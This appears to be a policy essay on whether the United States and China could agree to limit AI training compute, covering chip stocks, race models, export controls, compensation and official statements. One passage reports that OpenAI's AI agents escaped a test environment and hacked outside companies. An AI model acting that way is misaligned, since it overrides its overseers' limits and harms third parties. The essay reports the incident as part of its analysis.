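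Equal percentage cuts may hurt the follower more than the leader, even though they look fair. Suppose the leader has 10 million chips, the follower has 2 million, and each needs 900,000 for ordinary commercial services. That leaves the leader 9.1 million for research and the follower 1.1 million, a ratio of about 8:1. After a 50 percent cut, they have 4.1 million and 100,000 left for research, a ratio of 41:1.

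If both sides were limited to 2 million chips, the leader would lose 8 million and the follower none. If the limit were 6 million, the leader could hand over 4 million to the follower instead of scrapping them, but it would still lose its lead. Negotiators could also choose a ratio between equality and the current one, as the naval powers did in the 1920s, but they would then have to argue about what it should be.

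Limits on total chips would also affect many users who don't train advanced models. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI laboratories. A ceiling on each training run would not affect those users, which is a good reason for both governments to prefer it.

### Who has the compute

The actual division is fairly close to the example. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, from customs records, that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for everyone else. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Applying Epoch's percentages to that total would give about 12.3 million for the United States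 and 1.7 million for China, though both stocks have probably grown since.

The American advantage over China in AI chips is about 7:1 by location and at least 14:1 by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the total and five American companies owned 71 percent.

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thought rented chips could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If Epoch's 10 percent covers the other three-quarters of that compute, adding the rented chips would reduce the American advantage to between 5:1 and 6:1.

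Smuggling makes the Chinese total especially uncertain. Epoch estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of China's total. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese figures, which run to July 2025, as lower bounds because little information is available.

Even if verification revealed all of these chips, governments would still have to agree on how to count them. Under a freeze, China would have to declare chips it had obtained in violation of American export controls, and the United States would have to decide whether China could keep them. The two governments would also have to decide whether a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents from an American owner counts toward China's total, Malaysia's or America's.

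### Reasons to refuse and reasons to accept

A leader that expects its advantage to become decisive has a strong reason to refuse, since monitoring would warn the follower. Daley thinks an agreement on warning is plausible when neither side expects a small lead to last, both expect development to continue, and the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefit of secrecy. A shared danger gives the leader another reason to accept, because being ahead would not protect it from an AI system that escaped human control.

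A country that is behind in AI may refuse a freeze that keeps it behind, but it should welcome one if it expects to fall further behind. Epoch estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. A Chinese government that believed this would have more reason to accept a freeze than one that expected its chip industry to catch up.

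Gan's model can show how these reasons combine. Each country's payoff is

**(1 − p) × (value of survival + share of control × value of control) − cost,**

where p is the chance of catastrophe and "control" means strategic control over what follows. Gan sets the value of survival at 1 and the value of control at 4, but acknowledges that no evidence guides these numbers. A race costs each country 0.8 and a pause costs 0.2, and the chance of catastrophe under a pause is 10 percent. Gan gives each country half the control. Changing this so that the leader expects 80 percent of it from a race produces these payoffs for the leader:

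| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Race | Pause that preserves the 80 percent share | Pause that ends with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 2.56 | 3.58 | 2.50 |
| 40 percent | 1.72 | 3.58 | 2.50 |

When the danger is 20 percent, the leader gains from any pause that leaves it with at least 52 percent of control. The follower expects 0.64 from a race and would get 0.7 from a pause even if it had no control afterwards. Many divisions of control would therefore benefit both sides, and choosing among them is ordinary bargaining. If the follower instead expects 60 percent of control from a race, it will reject a pause that leaves the leader with 80 percent, but both would still gain if the leader got 60 percent and the follower 40.

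The dispute becomes a commitment problem if the follower cannot promise to stay behind. It might use the pause to build up its chip industry and restart on equal terms. The leader would then expect 2.50 from the pause and 2.56 from the race, so it would refuse the pause, even though both sides would benefit from one that preserved the 80–20 division. The follower would gain 1.86 from ending up level and could in principle compensate the leader, but most of that gain is future control, which it cannot transfer before it has it. If a race carries a 40 percent danger, the leader will accept the pause even if it expects to lose its lead.

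Finally, a pause may benefit neither side. If each country loses 2 instead of 0.2 by pausing, because the pause delays medicines and economic growth, the two together get 1.4 from pausing and 3.2 from a race with a 20 percent danger. No division of control could then make both prefer the pause.

In practice, nobody could classify the dispute this neatly. Neither government would know how dangerous the other really thought a race was, and either could bluff about its own view to get better terms.

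### Why a close race may be more dangerous

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presented the first formal model of a race to build superintelligence, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. In the model, competition can lead developers to neglect safety, and knowing too much about a rival's progress can make this worse.

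An example with two states shows how this can happen. Each state's capability is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each state then chooses a level of carefulness, also between 0 and 1. The state with the higher capability minus carefulness wins, and the winner's carefulness is the chance that its system is safe. The winner gets 1 if its system is safe, and both states get 0 if it is not.

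If the loser gets nothing and both states know each other's capability, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. A lead of 0.5 gives a 50 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 gives a 90 percent chance. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses a carefulness of 0.5. The average chance of disaster also depends on what the loser gets when the winner's system is safe:

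| Loser's payoff | Both capabilities known | Neither capability known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.5 | 42 percent | 0 percent |

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2024) studies safety choices when states know different amounts about each other's capabilities. Gan describes its central question as how uncertainty and the decisiveness of the race affect risk. Knowing each other's capabilities raises the average risk in this setting because states that find they are nearly level abandon most of their precautions. When the race is less decisive, losing is more tolerable, so the follower is less willing to take reckless risks to win and the leader can be more careful.

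These models suggest a problem with an agreement based on equal totals. Equality may persuade the follower to sign, but if the agreement collapsed, the race that followed would be closer and probably more dangerous. Monitoring would also have shown both sides how close they were. The leader could therefore argue that it should keep its advantage for safety reasons, and this argument could be right even though it serves the leader's interests. However, equal chip stocks would not guarantee equal capability, because one side might have better researchers or methods.

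Roussel and colleagues compare racing with a complete pause, assuming that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They vary the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the system and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build it. Four outcomes are possible:

| What the states prefer | Outcome |
|---|---|
| both would pause whatever the other did | a pause |
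| each would pause only if the other did | a pause if they trust each other, otherwise a race |
| the leader would pause but the follower would race | the follower tries to overtake |
| both would race | a race, especially when they are nearly level |

Perfect verification would help most in the second case, because each state could see that the other had paused. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds a similar result in a model of competing companies. When the risk is high relative to profits, each company wants to stop only if its rivals stop, and imperfect monitoring turns the decision into a war of attrition. In the third case, the follower would stop only if it were paid or credibly threatened. In the fourth, better monitoring would not change what either side wanted.

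Roussel and colleagues find that a pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller and the feared harm is greater. They argue that fear of losing control is growing, but their evidence includes many expert statements and opinion polls, which may not reflect what national leaders believe. Two of the seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has strong public support. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Its analysis is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting which outcome the United States and China face.

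### Chips and export controls as payment

If the follower needs an incentive to join, chips are an obvious choice. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, and in November 2026 the best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said China had ordered few H200s because it wanted to build its own chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

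China had also delayed accepting H200s earlier that year. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia had made about 250,000 of them by early March, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Beijing to approve imports. Later that month, Nvidia said it had the approvals and would restart production. A government that wants to avoid depending on foreign suppliers may value relaxed export controls much less than one would expect from the number of chips.

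On 16 November 2026, the American government restricted rented compute as well. According to Barik's *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy*, the new rule requires overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies to get American permission before receiving certain advanced chips. China said the rule violated understandings between the two countries' leaders, and it threatened countermeasures.

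Eight days later, however, China extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These minerals are important for chips and military equipment, and China had imposed the ban in 2024 to retaliate against American chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The extension lasts only until 27 January 2027, so China can soon use the ban as leverage again. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* quotes a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry as saying Beijing was being patient but could still act.

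American export policy may also respond to diplomacy. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on a company suspected of diverting chips, to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. But that doesn't make a promise to relax export controls credible, because senators have proposed giving Congress power to review chip licences, and a later president could restore the controls. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that on 25 November, the day after that extension, Washington announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on China.

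Delivered chips create the opposite problem, because the leader cannot easily take them back. Harack and colleagues think transfers of chips or knowledge are limited mainly by whether the recipient can show that it won't use them against the sender. In Gan's model, a follower that had the leader's compute but was still six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from secretly breaking a pause would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. With Gan's other assumptions unchanged, that much monitoring would cost more than the countries gain from cooperating, so giving the follower that many chips would make the pause impossible to sustain.

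The leader could deliver chips in instalments and stop if the follower broke the agreement, but the follower would then worry that the leader might find an excuse to stop after getting what it wanted. Renting chips to the follower is safer for the leader than selling them, because the leader can cut off access at any time, but this also gives the follower less reason to rely on rented chips when planning its own industry.

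### Models, money and a joint project

The leader could instead offer the follower access to its best AI models. If the leader keeps the models on its own computers, it can limit dangerous uses and withdraw access, which it can't reliably do once the follower has a copy. But the leader would also have a record of what the follower's companies and agencies asked. Those companies and agencies might use the models for ordinary business, but they would probably avoid using them for military or sensitive commercial work.

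Sharing revenue would avoid transferring technology. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Suppose the leader's companies earned 100 and the follower's earned 10, and each country put 20 percent of that revenue into a common fund and took half the total. The leader would pay in 20, the follower would pay in 2, and each would receive 11, so the follower would gain 9 and the leader would lose 9. Each payment could depend on compliance. But a government would have to tax its companies or persuade its legislature to pay a rival, and companies could move their profits to avoid contributing.

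Money could compensate the follower for lost sales and perhaps for slower growth. But it is a poor substitute for security if the follower fears that AI will eventually give the leader a decisive military advantage. The leader could then stop paying, and the follower could do little about it.

In a joint project, the countries would pool chips and researchers and share what they built. Harack and colleagues consider pooled projects easier to verify than transfers, because members normally get enough information to see how a shared institution uses its resources. One precedent they cite is the European Coal and Steel Community, which covered industries important to both prosperity and security.

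Countries that joined a shared AI project would still dispute its terms. If votes were proportional to contributions and each country contributed all its chips, the leader would have five-sixths of the votes. If votes were equal, the leader would lose control over most of what it had contributed. The members would also have to decide where to put the data centre and who could copy the finished model. A member that left could use what its researchers had learned to start a race from a stronger position. The project would therefore work best if each side had more to lose by leaving than it could gain from that knowledge.

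None of these payments alone makes a promise credible. As with the tariff truce, small, reversible exchanges are probably easiest to sustain, but they may not be enough to compensate a country that expects to lose decisive power.

### Countries with little compute

Most countries would not be part of an agreement between the United States and China, and their interests differ from those of either country. A country with 10,000 chips like those in the example could perform only about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so a ceiling of 10²⁶ would not affect it yet. A worldwide freeze would prevent it from catching up. Equal percentage cuts would be worse for it, because it would have to give up some of the few chips it has.

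Europe also has a lot to lose from a freeze. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that European AI data centres will have around 2 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, if developers complete most of their announced projects. A European government might support a limit on the largest training runs because it fears an accident, but oppose a limit on chips if it would leave Europe dependent on American or Chinese services.

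Countries that host data centres could weaken an agreement if they stayed outside it. If the United States and China froze only the chips on their own territory, their companies could rent new ones in Malaysia or Singapore. Daley thinks a real agreement would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services. Those states would want something in return, since they would lose investment under the agreement.

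Washington can also use pressure, as the November 2026 export rule shows. The rule requires additional licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think companies there are more likely to divert chips to China. Such pressure works while these countries need American chips, but it would weaken if China could supply good alternatives.

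A country with little compute can still have considerable bargaining power. One Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI, and American senators want the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. A limit on chip production would need the cooperation of these suppliers, who could demand compensation for lost sales.

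Poorer countries without chip industries or large data centres have much less leverage. The leaders could promise them cheap access to AI models in exchange for joining, which would be safer than giving a major rival the same access. But these countries could do little if the leaders later raised the price or withdrew the service. They would be in a stronger position if they formed a negotiating group with the countries that host data centres or supply the chip industry.

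## What governments and AI companies have said and done

By early December 2026 the United States and China had started a dialogue on AI, agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, and discussed "joint guardrails" that nobody had described. They had not announced negotiations on limiting training compute. The evidence about the obstacles to such a limit therefore comes mostly from speeches, essays and summit statements. It is weak because a company that is ahead may propose rules that suit it, and a president may refuse in public what he would consider in private. The statements can still be usefully sorted into doubts about verification, disputes over terms, and objections to restraint itself.

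### AI companies ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. They were not yet asking for a slowdown, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Their reason, quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, was that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration."

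That is a Prisoners' Dilemma, and Axios called it one in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt. Employees of several rival companies signed the letter, so it probably wasn't a scheme to help one of them. But asking for tools required little sacrifice from them, and they did not say who should slow down or by how much, where a dispute over terms would begin.

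Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more specific that September, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance." Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

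The first two steps are much easier than the third. The American government can order an American company to admit evaluators and punish it if it refuses, but nobody has that authority over both the American and Chinese governments. Employee-level access would also be about the most dangerous kind of inspection for rivals to allow each other.

Amodei wanted a slowdown that would not sacrifice the American lead, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed restrictions on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Altman agreed with him and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei may be entirely sincere,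 but a slowdown in which everyone keeps their place would favor his company as the leader.

In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei moved further away from a compute limit. He preferred to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He also suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. By then, Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him as still calling a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders disagreed and have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

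The effect of a waiting period in one country depends on what the other country does. Suppose that developers in both countries need 120 days to produce a new generation of models, and that the follower is 180 days, or one and a half generations, behind. If only the leader waits 90 days between generations, it needs 210 days for each one, and the follower catches up after about 14 months. If both wait, the follower stays one and a half generations behind. This example overstates the effect, since companies could keep working with older models during the wait, but it shows why an American company would want China to accept the same rule and why China might refuse.

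### Trump's refusal

President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins." His administration had taken a similar position since early 2025. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that worrying about safety would not win the AI future, and in September an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised global governance of AI.

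The US government opposed a general slowdown but was willing to hold back particular products when it thought they were dangerous. In the summer of 2026 it restricted several American models, as Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. In late September the government also persuaded six companies to sign a pledge on internal oversight. After a follow-up meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month and have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The auditors would check the companies' models, and China would learn nothing from them about American chips unless Washington chose to share the findings.

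Trump changed his tone on 20 November, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen. He told reporters that "super intelligence", his name for AI, "may be too super" and that the two leaders would set up joint guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when anyone would negotiate them. In the same appearance he said he wanted China to get only older chips. He was also under pressure at home from technology outages and from voters who opposed new data centres, so he may have made the announcement mainly for those voters.

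### What China has asked for

China has publicly supported AI governance more than the United States has, but it has mostly asked for access and equal standing. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI and opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies that obstruct other countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that the technology could end up restricted to a few countries and companies. Neither proposal included a limit on training compute or inspectors to enforce one.

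The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi again urged AI safeguards at the White House on 24 September 2026, while Trump resisted curbs. But Chinese commentary on Amodei's plan was hostile. Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, called it an attempt to curb China's development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude China from global governance. This repeats the complaint in the 2023 initiative, though a party newspaper's opinion isn't a negotiating position.

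These objections resemble Germany's demand for equal rights at the disarmament conference of 1932. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any pacing deal that would leave it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. China's stated principles also benefit it as the country that is behind. Equal rights to develop would bring it better chips, and Chinese companies gain users and influence abroad by giving away open models. This makes it harder to tell whether China is acting on principle or for advantage than it would be if China were ahead.

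China's position on inspection is harder to judge, since a government can call for international rules without saying who could inspect its data centres. China has long been secretive about its nuclear weapons, which suggests it would be reluctant to admit inspectors, though it might allow them into purely commercial sites.

### The dialogue with China

American and Chinese officials had held a first AI dialogue by 24 September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The next day the White House announced that the dialogue would continue and that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical. The Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI", and promised another exchange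 by November, while the Chinese promised one in November. Both governments described the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, which does not commit either of them to any restraint.

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

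Even this channel would require difficult choices. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other. He thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. An honest report that an AI agent had escaped might also reveal what the agent could do, so the transparency-security trade-off arises on a small scale even when governments only have to warn each other.

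Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether their officials also held the separate exchange due that month. Bessent said the leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese account said AI should stay under human control but named no specific limits on military systems. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

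Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring it would be extremely hard. To prove that an officer had approved an attack, an army might have to show a rival its command system, and the rival would still have to judge whether the officer had really considered the decision or just pressed a button. The agreement fits Fearon's expectation that governments will make vague commitments when they cannot enforce precise ones. It also fits the simpler explanation that both leaders wanted an announcement and neither planned to hand major military decisions to a machine anyway.

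Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China would allow. He said that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives China less reason to accept a limit now.

### Sorting the objections

The statements name several obstacles, and perfect monitoring would remove only some of them:

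| Who | Objection or condition | Would perfect monitoring meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| signatories of the July letter | nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together | partly, but they would still have to agree who slows down and by how much |
| Amodei, September | it is hard to verify what authoritarian governments do | yes |
| Amodei, September | a slowdown must not cost the United States its lead | no, it depends on the terms |
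| Trump and Bessent | the United States must stay ahead | no, it depends on the terms |
| Chinese government, 2023 and 2025 | other countries must not obstruct China's development | no |
| Amodei, November | a complete stop would give up great benefits | no |

Doubts about verification came mostly from people who wanted some kind of slowdown, while the governments talked about staying ahead or being held back. Taken at face value, the statements point to unequal gains as the main obstacle between the governments, along with considerable doubt in Washington that restraint is desirable at all.

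These statements are hard to take at face value, partly because "we must not lose our lead" can mean several things. A president might expect China to cheat, in which case monitoring would help. He might think that any terms China would accept are too equal, which is a dispute over distribution. Or he might doubt that China would stay behind after a pause, which is a commitment problem. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said that American companies needed their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks, which is compatible with all three concerns. It would be revealing to know whether the US government would accept a perfectly verified limit that preserved its lead, but nobody seems to have made it answer that question.

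### Who is paying for verification

Fearon's test is whether governments that say they cannot trust each other are trying to improve their monitoring. A good precedent is Project Vela, a research programme to detect nuclear tests with seismographs and satellites, which the American government funded from 1959 while it was negotiating a test ban. The research also served American intelligence, but it answered questions the negotiators were asking.

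The best-known public programmes on AI safety aim mainly to make AI systems safer, not to help governments check on each other. In July 2025 the British government announced £15 million for the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under human control. Britain's ARIA research agency has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical guarantees of safety. Both might produce methods that inspectors could use, but even excellent tests of a government's own models would not show how many chips a rival was using.

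The US government has shown more interest in tracking chips, but for enforcing export controls. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring features that confirm the location of advanced chips, to keep them out of countries of concern. The same technology could help verify a treaty. But the US is not necessarily seeking an agreement with China if it develops the technology to keep chips out of China, and Chinese officials may come to see location checks as another restriction.

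Joint technical work has also developed mainly among friendly countries. Government AI safety institutes from several of them tested AI models together in 2024 and 2025, but China was not a member of their network. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described would include China. Neither that exchange nor the incident channel would show one government whether the other was carrying out a forbidden training run. The kind of joint trial Daley recommends would test equipment that might detect such a run.

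This is some evidence against the idea that verification is holding Washington back. Officials who badly wanted a limit and feared only cheating would have good reason to take up the July letter's request, and what they have publicly discussed with China so far is much more modest. But the evidence is weak, because intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories can fund monitoring research in secret, and a year is a short time to set up an international programme. Some officials may also have given up on monitoring as hopeless.

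### Three explanations for the absence of talks

Governments may have avoided talks because they expect that no limit would be enforceable, because they are waiting for better terms, or because at least one of them would rather have no limit. Talks would be unlikely in all three cases, so their absence is very little evidence for any one explanation over the others. If the three explanations start out equally likely, and the chance of a year without talks is 95 percent under the first, 90 percent under the second and 100 percent under the third, then after such a year their probabilities would be 33, 32 and 35 percent.

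An unusual act would be much more informative. If a publicly funded joint trial had a 60 percent chance of happening under the first explanation, 30 percent under the second and 10 percent under the third, then seeing one would raise the first to 60 percent. These figures are invented, but the order seems right, because a government with no interest in a limit has little reason to help make one enforceable. Other acts would help to separate the explanations too:

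| If ... | Limits looked unenforceable | Governments were holding out | No mutual interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| a joint trial shows that monitoring works and is safe | serious talks follow | they keep arguing over levels and ratios | little changes |
| Washington offers better chips in return for a limit | talks still stall over cheating | Beijing bargains over how many | Beijing refuses, unless the chips are worth more than what it gives up |
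| an AI accident frightens both governments | they spend more on monitoring | they make concessions faster | they consider a limit for the first time |

The explanation may differ between the two countries. Trump's statements up to September fit a lack of interest quite well, while China's demand for equal rights looks more like holding out for better terms. If both readings are right, neither a Chinese offer of full access nor a change of mind in Washington would produce a treaty on its own.

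Governments other than those of the United States and China can do little to force an agreement. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants wealthy countries to agree on a "pact" on common AI standards at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises a Politico article, reports that someone familiar with the discussions compared the approach to a coalition of the willing, but that the plan would need American and Chinese approval. A threat to go ahead without the holdouts, like the one France and Germany made to Britain in the 1980s, would be much less effective against the United States and China, since all other countries together have only about 18 percent of the world's AI compute.

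Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. If the joint guardrails include a number, such as a level of compute or capability above which each government must notify the other, the two sides will have to decide where to set it and how to check it. Their arguments over those points would be better evidence than their statements so far.
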